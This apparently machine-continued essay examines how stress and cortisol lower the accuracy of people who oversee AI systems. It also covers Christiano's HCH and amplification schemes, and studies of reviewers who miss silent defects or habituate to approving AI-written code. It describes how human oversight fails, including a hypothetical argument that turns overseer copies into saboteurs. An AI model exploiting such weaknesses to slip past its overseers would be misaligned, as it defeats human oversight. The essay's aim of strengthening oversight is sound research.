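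Harsher stressors seem a more likely explanation for the larger losses in studies with long delays. Delay is measured from the start of the stressor, and harsh stressors tend to be long. Researchers can test someone four minutes into an experiment if the stressor is three minutes of ice water, but not if it is a 15-minute interview or an hour as a mock prisoner. When Shields and colleagues took study precision into account, delay no longer predicted the size of the loss. This fits the explanation, since their precision score includes severity. The slope of 0.006 is poor evidence that an individual gets worse while waiting.

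Experiments with cortisol as a drug suggest the opposite. *Does cortisol influence core executive functions?* (Shields, Bonner and Moons, 2015) pooled these experiments and found no significant effects overall. Separating the drug's rapid effects from its slow ones showed that it rapidly impaired working memory by 0.315 standard deviations (p = 0.008) and improved response inhibition by 0.113 (p = 0.016). Both effects later reversed, with working memory better than normal slightly over an hour after the dose and inhibition worse at around three hours. The drug did not affect rule-switching.

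In the 2016 analysis, the effect of cortisol on working memory improved by 0.005 standard deviations per minute, so a loss of 0.315 would take about an hour to disappear. Shields and colleagues found that cortisol tablets had almost no effect on executive functions when they averaged over all tasks and delays, but early losses and later gains may have cancelled out. The timing may also partly explain why participants in the study by Margittai and colleagues fell for more tempting wrong answers 45 minutes after taking cortisol, when the drug still seems to do harm.

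The two slopes differ significantly (p = 0.005). One possible reason why stress would not show the drug's late benefit is that a hostile interview also sets off noradrenaline release, inflammation and brooding, which the tablets do not. Another is that the tablets raise cortisol several times as much as stress does, and the slow effects may need a rise that large.

Weckesser and colleagues followed their 303 men for an hour, which avoids the problem of comparing different studies. According to their summary, stress impaired response inhibition mainly 40 to 80 minutes later, although it slowed stopping most at the start. The timing is also inconsistently defined, because the notes to their graphs put the late phase at 30 to 60 minutes after the stressor ended. The effects were too small to establish a trend in either direction.

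### Fast and slow actions of cortisol

Cortisol acts on brain cells through two kinds of receptor (Lipka, Rosada and colleagues, 2023, *No changes in triple network engagement following (combined) noradrenergic and glucocorticoid stimulation*). Mineralocorticoid receptors bind cortisol readily, so they fill up as soon as it reaches the brain, 15 to 30 minutes after the noradrenaline surge. The early effects of this binding do not depend on changes in gene activity, and they work with noradrenaline to keep a person vigilant.

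Glucocorticoid receptors bind cortisol less readily than mineralocorticoid receptors do, and fill up only after it has accumulated for about an hour. They produce most of cortisol's slow effects that work through genes, which last for hours or days and help to end the stress response.

*Dynamic adaptation of large-scale brain networks in response to acute stressors* (Hermans, Henckens and colleagues, 2014) extended this two-stage pattern to whole brain networks. It is the basis of the network shift models, in which the salience network dominates during stress and the control network afterwards. These models predict that in the second hour people will be calmer and better at complex thinking than if they had not been stressed.

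The evidence for the first stage is mixed. Lipka and colleagues cite a review in which stress fairly consistently increased activity and connections within the salience network, but most studies found no change in the control network. Clemens, Wagels and colleagues (2017), in *Alerted default mode*, scanned volunteers before and after a mild social stressor and found stronger connections afterwards in the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander. That would fit with the volunteers still brooding about what happened.

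For the second stage, Lipka and colleagues cite three encouraging findings. Ninety minutes after a psychosocial stressor, connections within the salience network were weaker, and those between the control network and the cerebellum were stronger. Seventy-five minutes after a cortisol tablet, the amygdala responded less to emotional faces. Four hours after a cortisol tablet, people did better on a working-memory task and had more activity in the prefrontal cortex. Only the last finding came from a test of thinking, and the people tested had taken cortisol rather than been through something stressful, so it is weak evidence that people think better a few hours after a stressful event.

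Their own experiment did not support the theory. They gave 165 men cortisol, yohimbine (which raises noradrenaline), both or neither, and scanned them at rest about two hours later. Connections within the salience, control and default mode networks were the same in every group, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no change. The men had not been stressed, and the analysis left out scans taken during tasks, so the theory could still be right about stress. Weckesser and colleagues' trial found no late improvement either, but its last tests came about 75 minutes after the stressor began, which may be too early for effects that work through genes.

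Working memory worsens soon after a cortisol tablet and improves hours later, which fits the two-stage account well. The stress experiments show neither a reliable early loss nor a late gain, so they fit it poorly.

### The next few hours and the next day

Few experiments test people late enough to show how long the effects last. *Stress and long-term memory retrieval*, a systematic review, covers 25 experiments on how well stressed people recall what they learned earlier. Five tested people immediately after the stressor, 15 tested them 15 to 25 minutes after it began, four waited 30 to 45 minutes, and only one waited 90. Recall was mostly normal immediately after the stressor and either normal or worse between 10 and 45 minutes. An overseer depends on such recall whenever a question calls for specialist knowledge, but these experiments don't show when it recovers.

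Many experiments also rely on the effects being gone by the next day. Shields and colleagues excluded studies whose control participants had faced a laboratory stressor on the same day, but accepted a gap of one day. Doroc and colleagues left an average of four days between sessions and a minimum of one. If stress still impaired people a day later, those who had the stressful session first would do worse in the calm one than they otherwise would, and the experiment would understate the harm. Any such bias is probably small, but cortisol's slow actions can last for days, so it can't be ruled out.

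Repeated stress matters more for someone who reads upsetting questions every week. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which 21 men went through the TSST three times, a week apart. Their cortisol and blood-pressure responses shrank with repetition, but their IL-6 response did not. In another study, which repeated the stressor on consecutive days, the cortisol response shrank while the IL-6 response grew. People therefore seem to get used to a stressor in some respects but not others. Neither result shows whether the participants' thinking suffered.

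### What helps

Trials of stress remedies mostly measure cortisol, heart rate or anxiety. These are poor substitutes for measuring accuracy, because a larger cortisol response went with worse answers in some experiments and better answers in others. A remedy that lowers cortisol faster may make people healthier or more comfortable without improving their accuracy.

The most direct evidence is for removing time pressure, although it comes from an unplanned analysis. In the knapsack experiment, higher cortisol lowered accuracy mainly on problems where people ran out of time. Each standard-deviation increase in cortisol made running out of time 1.7 percentage points more likely (interval 0.2 to 3.3). Cortisol had no detectable effect on how long people took on the problems they finished. Stress seems to have slowed people only a little, so an overseer may need only a modest extension, or no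 fixed limit.

Going over the problem again also helps, as it did for the trainee doctors who reviewed their diagnoses. It reduces errors in general, whether or not the person is upset.

Reappraisal means reinterpreting an event so that it feels less threatening. The trials that taught people to see stress as useful found a small average gain in performance, but this teaching normally comes before the stressful task. Reappraising something after it has upset you may be harder. Liu and colleagues note that stress can undermine deliberate attempts to regulate emotion. A systematic search by Langer (2025) found only 14 studies on this question, 11 on acute stress and three on cortisol given as a drug.

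Slow breathing is inexpensive, and some evidence supports it. Liu and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which slow breathing and heart-rate biofeedback reduced stress and anxiety. In heart-rate biofeedback, people watch their own heartbeat on a screen and learn to influence it. Because slow breathing also changes the heart's rhythm mechanically, a better reading on a heart monitor does not prove that someone has recovered from the stress.

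The evidence on social support is more limited. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which support combined with a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, reduced the cortisol response. Participants took the spray before the stressor, so the experiment does not show whether support helps after a stressful event.

Stimulating the brain after the stressor can speed up hormonal recovery. In one study, cortisol fell faster after magnetic pulses over the left prefrontal cortex. A later study with a sham treatment suggested that the effect depends on the person's traits and the details of the procedure. Few employers would offer this treatment to an overseer.

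A simpler idea is to make it clear that the event is over. After a hostile interview, people may still wonder what the jury thought of them or whether more is coming. Liu and colleagues propose a trial in which experimenters would resolve these doubts for some participants and talk to the others for just as long without resolving them. For an overseer, the equivalent might be learning that a distressing scenario was invented. The trial is only a proposal, and the same review concludes that the best time for any treatment is still unknown.

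Rest is the most obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. A break of about half an hour after the TSST would have been enough for the average participant in the knapsack experiment to feel normal again. It is unclear whether the break would also have improved their answers, since the pooled stress experiments suggest, if anything, that people do worse when tested longer after the stress. To find out, researchers would have to stress a group of people, then let half of them rest while the other half kept working. In *Towards a Holistic Model of Time Dependent Stress Effects on Working Memory*, a trial that runs until April 2028, Christoph Geißler and his colleagues are investigating everyday interventions that target noradrenaline and cortisol in the brain.

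## How far distress would lower the quality of an overseer's answers

In the knapsack experiment, stress lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Whether a loss of that size matters depends on how the answers are used. Someone who wants a single opinion can accept a slightly less reliable one. But some proposals for supervising AI combine hundreds or thousands of small answers from one person into a single verdict, so slight losses could add up.

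### Many copies of one person

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, described such a proposal in 2016. He imagined a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine gives whatever answer Hugh would give if he could use the machine. Hugh can therefore hand parts of a problem to copies of himself, who can divide their parts among further copies. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

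Suppose someone asks Hugh whether an old bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. He might ask one copy how strong the beams were when new and another how much the rust has weakened them. The copy working on rust might ask a third how to read the inspection report. Hugh then combines the results.

HCH is an ideal, because no machine imitates a person perfectly. Iterated amplification is Christiano's method for approximating it:

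1. Train an AI system to imitate a person's answers.
2. Let the person answer harder questions with several copies of the system as assistants.
3. Train a new system to imitate the person and the assistants working together.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new system.

The hope is that the system becomes more capable in each round while its judgments still consist of steps that a sensible person would take. Christiano thought HCH was the best available precise definition of a person's considered judgment, although he said it had plenty of problems.

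If each copy fails on 1% of questions and Hugh relies on ten copies, about 10% of his answers will contain at least one failure. Christiano calls the task of reducing such chance failures reliability amplification. He suggests giving the same question to three copies, who discuss it, each propose an answer and then vote. If they fail independently, at least two of the three will fail in only about 0.03% of cases. The copies must also be able to agree on a good answer, and they must be about equally able, since a much cleverer copy could win the argument while being wrong. Arguing also leaves them less time to think.

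Voting does not help when the question itself makes Hugh fail. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a clever argument that persuades a copy of him to sabotage the group. Ten copies who read the same argument would all turn into saboteurs. He calls the task of making such questions harder to find security amplification, and his remedy is to divide questions into pieces too simple to do harm. He measures the complexity of a question Q as

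k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that someone picking questions at random would come up with Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in 100 million tries has a complexity of about 27. A piece is simpler than the whole if it could belong to many different questions. "When did this happen?" fits almost any historical enquiry, so the copy who answers it learns little about the original question.

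Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would include none that could corrupt a careful, well-briefed overseer. He would not assume this for 10^30 questions, and he does not know where between those numbers the assumption would fail. Dividing a question can also make the answer worse, just as a translation suffers if no translator sees the whole sentence. He acknowledges that the extreme version, in which no copy ever sees the whole question, cannot work on its own.

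Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's approach, suspects the problem is bigger. AI systems often go badly wrong on inputs unlike those they trained on, and Dai sees no reason to expect human judgment to do better, since it may be sensible only within a small range of familiar situations. Christiano agrees that people behave badly on some inputs and describes the disagreement as mild. They differ mostly on how important the problem is and how much anyone can do about it now. Another researcher replied to Dai that people can reason deliberately and notice when their intuitions are failing. Dai accepts that intuition and deliberate reasoning can check each other, but adds that both can be wrong in the same direction.

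Christiano and Dai worry about rare and drastic failures, whereas the experiments on stress measured average losses of a few points. These experiments cannot rule out rare failures, because even if none of 300 participants failed drastically, the true rate could be as high as 1%, and HCH might use thousands of copies of the overseer. The experiments can only show how much distress would worsen an overseer's ordinary answers.

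### Fresh copies and real people

In idealised HCH, every copy starts in the same state, presumably rested and calm, and stops existing once it has answered, so distress from one question cannot affect the next. A copy that answers within ten minutes will also finish before its cortisol has risen much.

Suppose a real overseer answers 48 questions in a day, one after another, spending ten minutes on each, and five of them are distressing. Suppose also that each distressing question lowers accuracy for 45 minutes, about as long as the bad mood lasted in the knapsack experiment. Each would then affect its own answer and the next three or four, or about 22 answers in total if the distressing questions are well spread out. If a fresh copy of the overseer answered each question, distress would affect only five answers. If each affected answer is two percentage points less likely to be right, average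 accuracy falls by 0.9 points for the real overseer and 0.2 for the copies. The 45 minutes is a guess, since nobody has established that accuracy recovers along with mood.

The distinction is less sharp in practice, because any trained approximation of HCH learns from the answers of real people, some of whom were upset when they answered. A system trained on many of these answers would still mostly learn the usual, correct answer if distress caused errors in no particular direction. But if distress pushed the answers in one direction, the system would learn that bias, and every copy would have it.

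### From the laboratory to the desk

A distressing text is near the mild end of Shields and colleagues' severity scale, and an overseer can take notes, so demanding work relies less on memory. Any loss of working memory is therefore probably small.

Time limits vary widely. According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, content moderators often have to decide whether to remove a post within 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times a shift. That is less than the 40 seconds Doroc and colleagues allowed for a knapsack problem. Someone checking a long proof may have hours.

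Overseers can also stop, ask for help or pass the question on. Participants in stress experiments may withdraw too, but the averages exclude those who do, so the results describe people who were willing to put up with the stressor. When an overseer refuses a question they might have answered wrongly, the missing answer is easier to notice than a wrong one would have been.

Based on the knapsack experiment, a loss of two points is a slightly pessimistic guess for an overseer without a deadline, and six points is a reasonable guess for one who runs out of time. The loss could be larger when a text is full of unpleasant details irrelevant to the answer, since the trainee doctors lost ten points when a written case described a difficult patient.

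### Illustration 1: a single answer

The figures in this illustration and the next two are invented, though the losses are roughly the size of those in the experiments.

Suppose a calm overseer answers 80% of difficult questions correctly. Distress lowers this to 78%, or to 74% under time pressure. If only one question in ten is distressing, accuracy over all the questions falls to 79.8%, or to 79.4% under time pressure.

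An employer would struggle to notice the smaller loss. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 78% with 80% probability takes about 6,500 marked answers from calm overseers and 6,500 from distressed ones. Detecting a fall to 74% takes about 770 from each group.

### Illustration 2: ten steps in a row

Suppose an answer depends on ten steps, and a mistake in any of them makes it wrong. If the overseer gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^10. Lowering p from 98% to 96% then lowers the chance of a correct answer from 81.7% to 66.5%.

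An increase in the error rate from 2% to 4% is a doubling, which is more than the evidence suggests. In the knapsack experiment, people got about a fifth of whole problems wrong, so losing two percentage points of accuracy meant about a tenth more errors. The paramedics who calculated drug doses after a stressful scenario made about a third more errors. If the error rate on each step rises by a tenth, from 2% to 2.2%, the ten-step answer is right 80% of the time, compared with 76% if it rises by a third, to 2.7%.

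Distress may not affect every step either. If Hugh gives the ten steps to ten fresh copies and only two of the steps contain anything upsetting, then even if the error rate on those two doubles from 2% to 4%, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.98^8 × 0.96^2, or 78%.

Long chains often go wrong even when everyone is calm. With 98% accuracy per step, an answer that depends on 100 steps is right only 13% of the time. HCH therefore needs a way to catch errors regardless of distress, and a good one would also catch many of the errors that distress adds. If three independent copies voted on each of the ten steps, the answer would be right 98.8% of the time with calm copies and 95.4% of the time with copies that were 96% accurate, which reduces the gap from 15 points to about three.

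### Illustration 3: a vote of three

Suppose three overseers answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with probability p of being right. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

probability that the majority is right = p^3 + 3p^2(1 − p)

If overseers err independently, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time when each overseer is right 80% of the time, and 83% of the time when each is right 74% of the time. Three distressed and hurried overseers who vote (83%) are therefore slightly more accurate than one calm overseer working alone (80%).

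The calculation depends on the errors being independent, but copies of one person tend to make the same errors. If Hugh misunderstands a technical term, so does every copy of him. The same happens when a question upsets every copy in the same way. The table shows how shared errors affect the vote. Each overseer still gets 26 of 100 distressing questions wrong, but on some of those questions all the overseers give the same wrong answer. On the rest they err independently.

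| Errors that all overseers share | Errors that are independent | Majority of three is right | Majority of a very large group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 83% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 16 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 6 | 79% | 80% |
| 26 | 0 | 74% | 74% |

A few shared errors hardly matter with three voters, because a group that small would leave some independent errors anyway. They matter a great deal in a large group, because adding copies eventually removes the independent errors but none of the shared ones. A scheme that relies on huge numbers of copies is therefore at less risk from a small random loss of accuracy than from a rarer reaction that all the copies share.

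### Haste, bias and refusal

The best evidence that distressed people err in the same direction comes from the knapsack experiment, where people who ran out of time were more likely to answer "no" the higher their cortisol was. An overseer who runs out of time while looking for a mistake in an AI system's argument might likewise answer that there is none, and three hurried copies would then all approve the same faulty argument. Majority voting also lowers accuracy when each copy is right less than half the time. If three copies err independently and each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right 43% of the time.

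Evidence for other kinds of shared bias is patchy. Frightened people judge risks to be greater, and child protection workers gave higher risk ratings when a parent was confrontational, so a group of distressed overseers might be too strict with harmless answers. But disgust about something unrelated did not make moral judgments noticeably harsher, and *The effect of acute stress response on conspiracy theory beliefs* found no sign that stress makes everyone more credulous, although the experiment could have missed a small shift.

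An overseer may also refuse to answer. For a single question, this does less harm than a hasty answer, because the missing answer is obvious. A colleague can take over, and if the colleague is calm and right 80% of the time, the refusal has only caused a delay. Refusals do more harm when they cluster on one kind of question. If every copy of Hugh declines that kind, asking more copies doesn't help, and a system trained on his answers has no examples of how he would have handled it.

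### What studies of overseers and annotators have measured

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have upset people who supervise AI systems and then measured how accurate their verdicts were. The closest studies are about inattention, fatigue and reliance on AI advice.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In some tasks the code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. When the checks failed visibly, participants readily recognised that the code was faulty.

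Participants missed 61% of defects without any deliberate stressor, which is a far bigger problem than the few points that distress might add. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so this does not establish that slower reading would have caught more. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish the caught defects from the missed ones, which gives little reason to think employers could spot unreliable verdicts by monitoring overseers' bodies.

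A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

Experience with an AI system may also make people less critical. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of code from AI agents by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of code from human programmers fell over the same period in the same projects. This looks like habituation, but some reviewers may have learned correctly that the code was usually fine,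 so the higher approval rate does not necessarily mean they made more errors.

Fatigue shows up in a similar way among people who label data for AI training. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three of them through successive batches of text. Their average run of consecutive identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement between them fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. Three people are too few to generalise from, and runs also get longer when a batch contains many similar texts.

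Two other sources are less relevant to distress than they sound. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, designed a system that reduced labelling errors by assigning questions to annotators according to their mood and fatigue. But the annotators were simulated, and the 2% or 4% loss from fatigue was assumed, much like the numbers in the illustrations above. The annotators in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) were real people, who reported that toxic content distressed them and reduced the time they were willing to work, but these reports don't show whether the quality of their work fell.

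### Leaning on the AI system's answer

Distressed overseers might also defer more to the AI system they are supposed to check. Time pressure seems to make people defer more, at least in some tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images. The AI estimates generally made them more accurate, but in about 7% of cases, an expert gave up a correct estimate because of a wrong AI estimate. This did not happen more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

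Researchers often measure how much people lean on advice with the formula

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model, in which the AI estimate counted nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and more when time was short. Giving advice half the weight is reasonable if it is independent and about as good as one's own estimate, but an overseer's job is to find out whether the advice is good.

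Other results differ. Rosbach and colleagues mention one earlier study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less. In the student thesis *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, time pressure had no significant effect on how often people took advice from ChatGPT or from another person. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) reports that pressure to perform well improved the decisions people made with AI advice, perhaps because they took the task more seriously.

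Time pressure is different from stress, and some older experiments found that stress made people trust automated systems less. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf used a design that suits the overseer's case better. They induced stress with the Trier Social Stress Test, then had people learn a pattern with advice from two AI partners, one reliable and one unreliable. This lets researchers separate a general change in trust from a loss of the ability to tell good advice from bad. Losing that ability would be worse, because the overseer could no longer do the job, whereas trusting every AI answer a little less would make them slower and more annoying to work with.

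### Safeguards

Removing deadlines has the best support, because stress did most of its harm when people ran out of time. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) cites studies in which people relied more on an AI system when they had little time to look at the problem before seeing its suggestion, and were less likely to follow it blindly when they had enough time afterwards. An overseer should therefore read the question and form a view before seeing the AI system's answer. A company whose moderators handle thousands of posts a day cannot give them unlimited time for every post, but it could let them set aside the few that upset them and return to those without a deadline.

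Adding a second reader takes more work but corrects errors whatever their cause. A third reader is needed only when the first two disagree. If each reader independently gets yes-or-no questions right 74% of the time, the first two disagree on 38% of them. This method uses an average of 2.4 readers per question and is 83% accurate, the same as having three readers vote on every question.

The second reader must not see the first verdict. The pathologists gave an AI estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and a colleague's opinion could easily influence a reader as much. Readers should also be as different as possible, since people with different backgrounds are less likely to make mistakes on the same question. HCH lacks this advantage because every copy is Hugh, but he could still give his copies different parts or wordings of the question so that fewer of them encounter whatever upset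 the others.

Letting people decline questions is easy, and some annotation projects already do it. In *ToxiREX* (2026), students who labelled toxic comments could stop at any point if the material became too much. This helps accuracy mainly because a refusal is visible, whereas someone who is upset and has to answer may give a quick wrong answer that looks like any other. Employers should pass each declined question to somebody else and keep count of them, because otherwise the most difficult subjects could drop out of the training data unnoticed. They should also avoid penalising people who decline, since few people would decline if they were penalised for it.

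The case for breaks and workload limits rests mostly on welfare. The annotators in *STEMTOX* (2025) received at most 50 samples a day and had a daily 15-minute well-being session. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators in a resilience programme for 18 months, but the outcomes were their own reports of how they felt. *When Testing AI Tests Us* recommends adapting moderators' coping strategies for people who deliberately provoke AI systems into harmful behaviour. One strategy is to keep an emotional distance from the material at work while staying sensitive to distressing events in everyday life. These measures may be good for overseers, and preventing burnout matters for keeping them in the job, but it is unknown whether the measures make their answers more accurate.

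For real overseers, a break after a distressing question at least gives their mood time to recover before the next one. Fresh copies in idealised HCH would not need a break. Where fatigue or habituation is the bigger worry, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists rotating people between tasks and reviewing past decisions. It also recommends that nobody approve an AI system's output if they benefit from it. These measures do not require knowing whether distress, boredom or self-interest caused a bad verdict.

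*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* reports two studies in which blurring distressing images or removing their colour did not meaningfully reduce anxiety or negative feelings, even when people chose the change themselves. Some earlier research had found benefits; for example, people found stylised images of surgery less repulsive. For written questions, a neutral summary could help more than blurring does for images, because it would remove irrelevant details like those that accompanied the trainee doctors' ten-point loss. But somebody has to read the original to write the summary, and may leave out a detail that the answer depends on.
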